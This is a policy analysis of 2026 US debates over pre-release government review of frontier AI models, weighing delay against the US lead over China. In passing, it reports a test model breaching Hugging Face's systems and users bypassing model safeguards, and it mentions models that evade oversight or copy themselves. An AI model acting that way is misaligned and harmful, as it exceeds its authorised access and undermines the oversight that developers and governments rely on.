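A review can delay the release of a finished model or slow development of the next one. Only slower development directly reduces what a country's developers can build. While examiners test a finished model, its developer can usually keep training the next one and let its own researchers use the finished one. A review slows development if it diverts engineers or computers, or if the company needs revenue from the finished model to pay for its next project.

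Reviews vary widely in length. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took only a week, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in a limited preview. The order that Trump postponed would have provided a 90-day window, which the White House later cut to 30 days. Abiri recounts that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models got through the filing process within weeks once officials had standardized the paperwork.

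Staff costs are harder to establish. Computing is cheap. UK AISI calculated that one full attempt at the 32-step network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 at Anthropic's advertised prices, and it made ten attempts per model. Expert time costs much more. If CAISI had spent its current $10 million a year from the first agreements until May 2026 solely on its 40-odd evaluations, each would have cost less than $440,000 on average. This is a crude upper limit, and it excludes the cost of specialists on loan from other agencies.

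Developers also have to provide engineers to set up access, answer questions and fix the problems examiners find. Taking up these engineers' time is the most direct way a review can slow development, but there seem to be no public figures on how much time is involved. The company would have needed to do some of the work anyway, such as fixing a serious flaw.

Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the resources to review every model that might be waiting during a 90-day window. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had noted that developers released six models in a recent three-month period. If a model arrived every 15 days and a single team of examiners reviewed them one at a time, taking 30 days each, the first model would wait 30 days, the second 45 and the sixth 105. A second team would keep every wait at 30 days, so part of the delay that opponents of mandatory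 review fear depends on the budget for examiners.

### The arithmetic of delay

In an illustrative case where the United States leads by 180 days, a 90-day wait for review equals half the lead, and a 30-day wait equals a sixth. These fractions make review look very damaging to the lead, especially if the wait for each new model uses up another sixth.

Review delays add up if a developer must wait for each review to end before starting its next model. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model and every review takes 30 days. If the company has to wait, its first release is 30 days late, its second is 60 days late, and the delay keeps growing. If it can work on the next model during the review, every release is 30 days late.

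| Model | Release without review | Release with overlapping reviews | Release when reviews block the next project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Second | Day 120 | Day 150 | Day 180 |
| Third | Day 240 | Day 270 | Day 330 |
| Fourth | Day 360 | Day 390 | Day 480 |

Overlapping reviews of *r* days delay every model by *r* days, while the delays from blocking reviews add up, so the *n*th model is *nr* days late. With blocking reviews, a rival that kept up its own pace would erase the 180-day lead by the sixth model if each review took 30 days, and by the second if each took 90.

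Most real reviews would fall between the overlapping and blocking cases. If an *r*-day review slows work on the next model by a fraction *f* while it lasts, the *n*th release is *r*(1 + (*n* − 1)*f*) days late. With a 30-day review that slows work by a tenth, the fourth model would be 39 days late, with only nine of those days due to slower development. This is much closer to the overlapping case. A defender of the race argument would need to show that *f* is large, and a good way would be to count the engineers whom past reviews kept from other work.

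The same sum with measured gaps, counting 30 days to a month, gives these results:

| Estimate of the gap | Gap in days | Share taken by a 30-day wait | Share taken by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all fields, May 2026 | 240 | 13% | 38% |
| Epoch AI, open against closed models, all fields, early 2026 | 120 | 25% | 75% |
| UK AISI, computer security, July 2026 | 120–210 | 14–25% | 43–75% |
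| Epoch AI, computer security, October 2026 | 180–210 | 14–17% | 43–50% |
| A couple of weeks, after Kimi K3's release | 14 | More than twice the gap | More than six times the gap |

Epoch's October estimate, the most recent one expressed in months, gives almost the same fractions as the illustration. If the gap is really a couple of weeks, even a 30-day wait would put a Chinese model on the market before its American equivalent. But in that case, ordinary differences in launch timing could also change who is ahead, and it is unclear how much security such a short lead could provide.

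These shares all refer to a lead in released products. A review that runs while other work continues uses up a much smaller share of the lead in what developers can do, perhaps almost none.

### Whether a later release helps the rival

A review helps a rival country if it slows the leading country's developers or causes them to lose customers to the rival. The delay alone doesn't help the rival, which would have had the same amount of time without the review. Publishing a model can also help the rival, because its engineers can learn from the model's answers.

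In distillation, a company trains its own model on the output of another. McGuire said in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations that an attacker may query the target model hundreds of thousands or even millions of times. In his view, this lets a company reproduce a significant part of a very expensive training process at almost no cost. American developers distill their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid others to distill their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distillation on a huge scale.

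The House committees reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. They wrote that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks that hide where requests come from. The committees are hardly neutral, and the American companies have a commercial interest in describing their competitors' success as theft. McGuire also noted that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests extraction, but a model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public internet.

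The Decoder, a technology news site, linked Kimi K3's weak hacking scores to a claim by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model. The model's uneven results fit this accusation. One possible explanation is that public versions of American models refuse many hacking requests, so copying their answers would teach little about hacking. But Moonshot may also have cared more about ordinary office work than hacking, which would produce the same pattern.

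If distillation matters as much as these accounts suggest, a later release could protect part of a lead. Suppose a Chinese company would need 240 days after a new American model's completion to match it alone, but only 150 days after its public release if it could learn from the model's output. If the American company releases the model as soon as it is complete, the rival catches up on day 150. If a review delays release by 30 days, the rival catches up on day 180. The American company stays ahead for 30 days longer, and its customers still have the model for 150 days before a Chinese equivalent appears.

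This benefit has a limit. In the example, waiting more than 90 days gains nothing, because by then the rival would do as well by working alone. The benefit disappears if the rival steals the model or queries it through one of the organizations with early access. And if the rival learns nothing from public models, it still catches up on day 240, but a 30-day review cuts the American product's time ahead in the market from 240 days to 210.

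In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make the related point that policymakers should ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and seems relatively fixable. The larger the American-derived part, the less China gains when American progress slows, but nobody has a good measurement of that part.

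Waiting also hurts developers. Brookings, a think tank, points out that developers pay for data centers and training by charging users. A company earns nothing from its best model while that model is under review, and it can't learn from users about faults it missed. A customer who needs a model today may build a product around a competitor's and not come back.

The risk of losing customers abroad seems greater when access is unpredictable than when it is late. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* describes what happened after the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, said the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.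 Their complaints concern sudden restrictions on who may use a model, so they are better evidence against improvised controls than against a review with a fixed end date.

Price probably affects adoption more than a few weeks' delay does. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are fast enough for routine tasks and can cost as little as a fiftieth as much (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). A customer who has chosen a Chinese model for that reason will not switch to an expensive American one just because it comes out in June instead of July. Delay would matter more to customers who need the best model available, who may also pay the most.

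Other policies may affect the gap more than review does. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. If so, stricter enforcement of both could offset the time taken by a 30-day review. The US lead would still be smaller than with stricter enforcement alone, but the claim that review decides who wins would be weaker.

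### Whether losing time is worse than skipping review

The last premise compares the harm from losing some of the lead with the harm a review might prevent. Let *v* be the security value of one day of lead, and *d* the number of days lost to the review. Let *p* be the chance that the review prevents a serious harm, and *H* the size of that harm. The race argument succeeds against the review only if *vd* is greater than *pH*. Nobody has convincing numbers for *v*, *p* or *H*, but the inequality still shows why the argument is weaker against a short review of a model that could help attackers than against a long review of a harmless one.

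Of the works discussed here, Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticizes this premise in the most detail. He accepts the goal of national security but argues that the case for giving up safety rules to serve it rests on three false assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation enough to matter, and that getting to the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

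Abiri's evidence is strongest on how fast capabilities spread. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage in a public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a well-known test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and far more private investment. Abiri gives good reasons for this. Performance that cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure use) in late 2022 cost seven cents two years later, about two-thirds of new foundation models in 2023 were open-source, and researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

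Some of these numbers exaggerate how far China has caught up. When both countries' models approach full marks on a test, the gap has to shrink even if one model is much better at harder tasks, and CAISI's private tests found such a difference. The 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If this figure is comparable with the earlier 1.7%, the American lead grew slightly rather than continuing to shrink.

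A more serious difficulty is that a country can stay ahead even if none of its individual advantages lasts. In Epoch's data, Chinese developers matched each American advance after some months, but American developers stayed ahead because they had advanced further by then. Someone who values being ahead at every moment can accept Abiri's evidence and still want to protect the lead. His evidence does rule out the hope that one sprint will settle the contest and leave time to deal with safety afterward.

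Abiri's case that rules do little to slow innovation is weaker, because much of it relies on analogy. He cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies of environmental regulation, which he reads as showing that such rules consistently drive innovation. He also credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with helping to produce Tesla. This evidence counts against the claim that regulation always harms an industry. But environmental rules typically give companies years to meet a standard, and any gains in innovation can take years to arrive. A pre-release review imposes a waiting period when a country's whole lead may be six months. Tesla's success is also weak evidence of how a mandate affects an average company.

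Abiri's comparison with finance is closer, since it involves government examiners and products awaiting approval. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorization by 40%, and companies that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Much of that difference probably reflects selection, because companies that get through such a program are likely to be better than average. Abiri acknowledges that rules can also do damage, noting that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

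The pharmaceutical example supports both sides. Abiri reports that the median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress began a series of reforms in 1992, and he credits fixed deadlines and better-resourced reviewers. This is good evidence that governments can make review much faster. But opponents of licensing still have a serious point, because 9.9 months is longer than any of the recent estimates of the US-China gap. If AI licensing took as long as today's drug reviews, Chinese developers could release equivalent models before American ones reached the public.

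On security, Abiri worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, models that help small groups make biological weapons in the medium term, and losing control of systems as capable as humans in the long term. He argues that racing makes each danger worse. His argument is mostly a forecast, and one gap in it is that American review can't remove a dangerous capability from a Chinese model that anyone can download. Review can still reduce the harm from American models and, if distillation is important, limit what Chinese developers can copy from them.

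Abiri concedes that the bargain might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure or breakthroughs in defense. The disagreement is therefore about whether a few months could ever be decisive.

### The reply that small delays compound

The best answer to Abiri is that a few months could become decisive once AI speeds up AI research. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention this worry when they refer to the "compounding cost" of slowing American development. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so an early delay would leave a developer further behind over time. Abiri's evidence that past leads were short would then be a poor guide, because it comes from a period when humans did nearly all the research.

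Suppose that research runs at twice its normal speed once a country's models reach a certain level, and that the United States will reach that level 180 days before China. American developers would make 360 days' worth of normal progress before China reached it. If review shortened the lead to 150 days, they would make 300 days' worth. They would therefore lose 60 days' worth of progress from a 30-day reduction in the lead, or 150 days' worth if research ran at five times its normal speed.

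This argument is strong against development delay but much weaker against release delay, because a company can use a finished model for its own research while the government examines it. In the illustration, the United States would still reach the higher speed on the original date. Compounding would become a problem if a review took key researchers away from their work, the government also restricted the developer's internal use of the model, or lost revenue reduced the number of chips the company could buy.

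Compounding also gives a country a reason to be careful about release. A model that speeds up research in California can do the same in Beijing once it is public, and tilmanr and Schaeffer include help from American models among the sources of Chinese capability. If that help is substantial, each extra month that only American researchers have the model would extend the lead. The two writers want American companies to slow down to leave more time for safety work, and they think this matters more if powerful AI is coming sooner than people expected. People who make the race argument see its earlier arrival as a reason not to slow down, because they think a rival would use the extra time to catch up.

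## The argument that rivalry is a reason for review

Fear of a rival can also be a reason to want government review of AI models, rather than to oppose it. A rival could steal a dangerous American model, copy its abilities, or use it against American banks and power grids. The government can't prepare for an ability it has never seen. If it gets the model early, defenders can repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable.

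People who start from the same premise as Sacks have argued that rivalry is a reason for review. Mahmood (2026) wrote that "America must achieve complete AI dominance" in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He praised the June 2026 order for advancing that aim, partly because it let national security agencies test the most powerful models. The Institute for Progress (2025), another think tank, had warned the government that spending on AI infrastructure would achieve much less if adversaries could easily steal the resulting models. It called developers' weak protection against hostile governments a market failure, presumably because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

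### Bessent and the banks

Treasury Secretary Bessent became the best-known supporter of review inside the administration, largely out of concern for the financial system. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that banks had warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure. The banks were worried about the Federal Reserve systems they use to pay each other. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, a volume that private alternatives could not handle. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about Mythos.

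Bessent usually mentions safety and the lead over China together. In June he described a "very difficult calculus" between innovation and safety, with the aim of keeping the lead. That week he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). He supported review even though in April he had put the lead at only three to six months, as reported in The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

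Bessent was also alarmed by the slow pace of AI policy, according to anonymous officials cited in Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues' *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026). He thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and banks. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe a faction, reportedly including Bessent, that wanted Trump to sign the order he had postponed. The order was voluntary, and Bessent kept saying that the government should not stifle innovation. By mid-May, even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring government approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

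### The Bannon letter

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted compulsory government approval of AI models. In May 2026 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and more than 60 others signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative group. They asked Trump for an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. Such licensing would go much further than the order Trump was then considering. About three dozen of the signers were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

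The letter compares powerful models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control strictly. It warns that models could help people design biological weapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. But the signers direct their anger at American companies. They wrote that "no private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy such technology without safeguards, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. They also said that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

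Rivalry between countries is a smaller part of the letter. The signers agreed that America should lead the world in AI innovation. They also complained that some companies had openly discussed selling their most capable systems to countries with different values, as summarized in The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The letter is good evidence that committed nationalists can favor licensing, but weaker evidence that fear of China led them to it, since most of their complaints would still apply if China had no AI industry.

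### The June order and the companies that welcomed it

The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains most of the security argument for review but does not make review compulsory. It says that advanced AI strengthens the country but raises new national security considerations. Its aims include hardening government and private computer systems against external threats and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. It creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Yet its first sentence attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, so the order uses rivalry to argue both for security precautions and against regulation.

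The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, thought the order's 30-day window was probably a compromise. Its analysts wrote in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that some officials were worried about cyberattacks, while others shared the industry's fear of losing the edge over China.

Several developers welcomed the order. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called it an important step toward "advancing innovation while protecting the security of the American public", Business Today (2026) reported. The next day, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also called it an important step and proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling for mandatory testing that covered more than computer security and for a legal power to block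 dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Support from these companies counts against the idea that voluntary review would cripple the industry. But their support committed them to little, because they had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, and CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice. Anthropic's proposal would place more demands on the company, but it would also bind competitors, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

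### How well the premises hold up

The danger of theft, copying and misuse is the best supported part of the argument. Unauthorized users reportedly got into Mythos in April despite its restricted release, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) noted in a letter to Trump on May 11. By September a Chinese model could reportedly build software attacks about as well as Mythos. But review doesn't prevent theft. Government access to a model may even give thieves another target, which is presumably why the order calls for protection against insiders and leaks.

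It is less clear that the government needs to see a model to defend against it. Grant's *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI* reports Sacks's objection that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. That was a fair description of Mythos. A developer can also warn defenders directly, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing.

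But both points depend on every later developer making the same choice. The government also knows things that companies don't, such as how its classified networks work and what foreign hackers are trying to do. If officials can't defend the country without seeing a model, a voluntary system has a weakness, because the developer that refuses may have the most dangerous model. The security argument therefore supports mandatory review better than the voluntary kind that Bessent helped to create.

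The value of early access depends on who the attacker is. Suppose defenders get a model 30 days before the public does, and a rival country needs 150 days after the public release to build an equivalent. If criminals can misuse the public version immediately, early access gives defenders a 30-day head start instead of none. If the safeguards on the public version hold, and the danger comes only from the rival's later model, the head start increases from 150 days to 180. The extra 30 days probably help much more in the first case, where the attacker need not be a rival country.

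Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a June event on export controls that even six days with a better model would let Americans find and plug holes, while a rival with the same advantage would exploit them. This is a good reason to value a lead, but the benefit he describes comes from plugging the holes.

The government may not have enough people to make the repairs. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported that earlier cuts had gutted federal security teams, and that critics feared the order would offer only performative reassurance. The order tells agencies to expand cybersecurity hiring, but that would take time. Project Glasswing's partners had already found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Another 30 days of searching would help only if someone used the time to write and install repairs.

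### Orderly now or panicked later

Frazier and Rozenshtein have a different reason for wanting a review process. They expect someone will eventually use AI in a serious cyberattack, perhaps after a developer releases a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws on a large scale. Without an established process, the White House would have to invent a response under intense political pressure. They predict that it would overreach, and they describe the choice as between well-considered rules that people can contest today and "indiscriminate and panicked" ones later. On this view, opponents of a mild order are making strict regulation more likely.

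The two writers concede several drawbacks besides delay. Helping to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access would let officials favor some organizations over others, and those outside the group might be less prepared for new attacks. The public could not inspect the classified benchmark that decides which models qualify. A voluntary program could also become the template for a mandatory one. They think the threat justifies these drawbacks but accept that reasonable people may disagree.

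Their prediction soon got a partial test. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Later that month, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. In a letter released in August, senators warned that even justified interventions could do harm if the standards behind them were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

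So officials without a working process did improvise, even before any major attack, which supports the first half of the argument. The evidence is much weaker for the second half, that an orderly process would prevent such interventions. The order was already in force, though agencies had not yet designed its testing framework, and the government could have used its export powers even if they had.

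Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, agrees on the problem but rejects this solution. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote his description of case-by-case government access as "opaque and essentially lawless". But Ball called the signed order a mistake and said it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". If he is right, a frightened government could use the orderly process to overreach more quickly.

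### What the security case leaves out

Arguments for review that focus on attacks by rivals tend to favor tests of hacking ability. The June order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Americans for Responsible Innovation had urged Trump to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and to consider models that evade human oversight or copy themselves.

Early access is also less useful against some of these dangers. A software company can repair a flaw in days or weeks, but hospitals can do little with a month's warning that a model can help design a pathogen. For such a model, a government would probably care more about keeping the capability away from attackers, through stronger safeguards or a restricted release. If developers agree to review only because defenders need a head start, the review may do little about dangers that defenders can't quickly address.

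Treating review as a security matter also moves it into classified settings. This makes sense because, as Kahn points out, CAISI's experts do not necessarily have the secret information they would need to assess some risks. But secrecy makes it harder to tell whether officials are treating companies fairly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary order but worried about the discretion it gives the director of the National Security Agency. He feared that the government could "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

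Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that officials withdraw from a review when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. It also proposed public reports and audits. In September the group was still asking the White House to publish its framework.

Early review also gives the government early use of whatever it finds. Under the order, agencies can get a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. The NSA, which leads the classified testing, collects foreign intelligence and defends American networks. If it finds a flaw in widely used software, it may have a reason to exploit the flaw instead of reporting it. The order sets up a way to coordinate repairs but has no rule for flaws that an agency would prefer to keep secret. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation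 and Security*, also lists the administration's cyber strategy, which covers offensive and defensive missions. People who mainly want their country to win the rivalry may see this as an advantage, but it makes the government a less impartial reviewer.

### Models that stay inside companies

The order also leaves a gap before release. Its 30-day window counts back from the date a developer plans to give a model to outside partners, so the window never starts for a model that stays inside the company. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to developers' own staff were about two months ahead of public ones. Companies need some of that time to add safeguards and make a model cheaper to run.

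Leaving these models unreviewed is especially risky for a country worried about theft, because a rival that stole one the government had never seen could have better hacking tools than the people defending American infrastructure. The institute notes that Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so the government has no view of its work. The institute also considers foreign employees a danger, but nationality alone is poor evidence that someone is a spy.

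A model can also do harm before release without being stolen. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the administration to investigate and to set clear rules for assessing advanced systems. In May the group had called pre-release checks "necessary but insufficient" and proposed that companies report serious incidents involving any of their models, released or not.

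The order lets developers ask whether models "under development" qualify for review, but the America First Policy Institute found it unclear whether the government would then get access. The institute suggested that the administration could extend the voluntary framework to internal models, require top companies to provide access to them, or have those companies report their best internal capabilities regularly, perhaps every month. The first two options would apply as soon as a model matched or exceeded the company's existing best.

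This trigger closes the gap, but it could apply very often because companies train new models constantly. If a company had to stop work each time, review would slow development, and the race argument is strongest against rules that do that. The institute asks for disclosure or access and does not propose a waiting period. Monthly reports would interfere least, although officials would then depend on the company's own tests.

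### Which danger matters more

In one of the two arguments from rivalry, the main danger is that the rival gets ahead, while in the other it is that the capability exists at all, because anyone who steals, copies or misuses it can do damage whichever country built it first. Bessent combined the two dangers in a remark about "China or some non-state actor" being ahead, quoted in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. But a criminal group can do damage without being ahead of American developers, as long as it has access to one of their models or to a Chinese model that is good enough.

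If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, someone who mainly feared a Chinese lead would have much less reason to worry about delay, but someone who feared attacks on banks would still want the banks to repair their systems before criminals could use the latest American model. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that officials feared this kind of misuse by criminals and terrorists.

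For hacking, the second danger seems more important, because the capability has spread to freely downloadable models within months and a short lead mainly gives time for repairs. That favors a quick review with enough staff to act on it. The first danger may matter more for a model that greatly speeds up AI research. Even then, a rival that stole the model would get much of the same speedup, so the argument for speed would also be a reason to check how well the developer protects the model.

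## The voluntary US review order of 2026

The arguments for speed and security both shaped the voluntary review order of 2026. Trump called off the first signing on May 21, citing the American lead over China, and on June 2 he signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Officials then set out the detailed rules in a framework that the White House has kept secret.

### The draft and the final text

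On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that it canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying in. Politico published a leaked draft the next day, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also printed the full text. The review provisions are in Section 3, which is almost identical in the draft and the signed order.

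| Provision in Section 3 | Leaked draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Official who decides which models are covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Selection of trusted partners | Developers and the government together | Developers and the government together |
| Commerce Department's role | Lead agencies consult the director of NIST | Lead agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
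| Clause 3(c), on licensing | Rules out reading the section as authority for licensing | Same wording |

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the shorter period the biggest change and noted that industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14 days. The draft had set 90 days, and the final order made about four-fifths of the cut they wanted.

The draft already contained the disclaimer about licensing when Sacks warned Trump that voluntary review might turn into licensing. The revision left the disclaimer unchanged and shortened the period, which addresses objections about delay but not the concern that a voluntary program might become a licensing system.

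### Why Trump postponed the order

Trump also told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order but did not say which ones, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold* (2026).

Others explained the dropped signing differently. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* quoted an anonymous source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and called the order "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe. Axios also reported that Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks had all spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to Semafor, the three men were able to persuade the White House to drop the signing because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already favored rapid development.

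Musk denied this, writing on X, "This is false." He added that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". His denial is compatible with Axios' timing if the two men talked on Thursday morning, after Trump had made up his mind, in which case the call could not have influenced the decision. The accounts also disagree about Sacks. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that he raised the industry's concerns on Wednesday night, while Frazier and Rozenshtein put his call on Thursday morning.

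The order also faced more ordinary problems. Gizmodo relayed reports that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies, so they would have been missing from the photographs. A technology industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws when it had no obvious expertise in them. The same source wondered whether a company that gave the US government a model for 90 days could still share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests.

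The June order partly tests these explanations, because it shows what had to change before Trump would sign. The Treasury kept its role, so doubts about that were probably not decisive. Trump signed without a ceremony, so he is unlikely to have cared only about who would attend one. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing on May 26, thought the critics objected to the government having any settled role, but a week later Trump accepted such a role with a shorter period.

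A dislike of regulation does not by itself explain why he signed 12 days after refusing. His stated reason explains it somewhat better, since someone worried about the lead would ask for a shorter wait. But so would a company worried about lost revenue, or a president who disliked the order but was under pressure to sign something. Officials were evidently still working on the order. The government's list of records in a later lawsuit includes a draft dated May 24, three days after the postponement, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

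A stated reason is a pretext if it played little part in the decision. Nobody can test whether Trump would have signed the May draft if China had been years behind, but some of the available evidence favors him. Axios reported on May 18 that the prevailing view inside the White House was already that light regulation would win the AI race, so he did not invent the reason for the occasion. However, he offered no estimate of how much of the lead 90 days would use up, which someone who feared losing it would want to know.

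The explanations also overlap. Someone who believes that regulation loses races will dislike regulation and cite China as the reason. Sacks reportedly made the China argument to Trump before Trump made it in public, so it could have been a sincere belief for one of them and a useful tactic for the other. Trump's motive doesn't affect whether the argument is correct, which depends on the size of the US lead and how much harm a delay would do, but it does matter for predicting what he will do next. Better evidence that a short review does little harm could change his mind if he was trying to protect the lead, but probably not if he simply hates regulation.

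### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, even though it houses CAISI.

The benchmark is a set of tests of what a model can do in computer security, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The threshold is secret, so a developer may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out. Section 3 partly addresses this by letting a developer ask the government about a model still under development.

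A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Without outside checks, the agency could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. The memo recommends that government-funded research centers with security clearances do the testing, while the NSA keeps the final decision. It estimates a first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million, or 3 to 7.5 times CAISI's annual budget. It also acknowledges that another layer of examiners would slow reviews, and delay is what opponents of review care about most.

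Under the order, the 30 days run up to the planned release to "other trusted partners", and public release comes later. News reports, such as O'Brien's (2026) *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release instead. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, reads the order as providing for a narrower release to partners first, and Fenwick concludes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that release to the open market can be delayed by more than 30 days.

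If the government has a model for 30 days and the trusted partners then have it for 20, the public would get it on day 50. If the United States leads by 180 days, that wait equals 28% of the lead, compared with 17% for the government's period alone. But a developer might have planned a partner stage anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In that case the order adds at most 30 days, and fewer if the government finishes early.

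Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order gives no criteria for this choice beyond its stated aims, which are to "promote secure innovation" and to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its systems and learn to use the model. But every additional partner makes a leak more likely. The federation's memo cites a similar program, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the government set up in 2021 without publishing rules for membership. Its first members were mostly the largest cloud and security companies, and the responsible agency's own advisers later recommended clearer requirements. If partners are chosen the same way under the order, the rural hospitals and community banks it is supposed to help may be among the last to get access.

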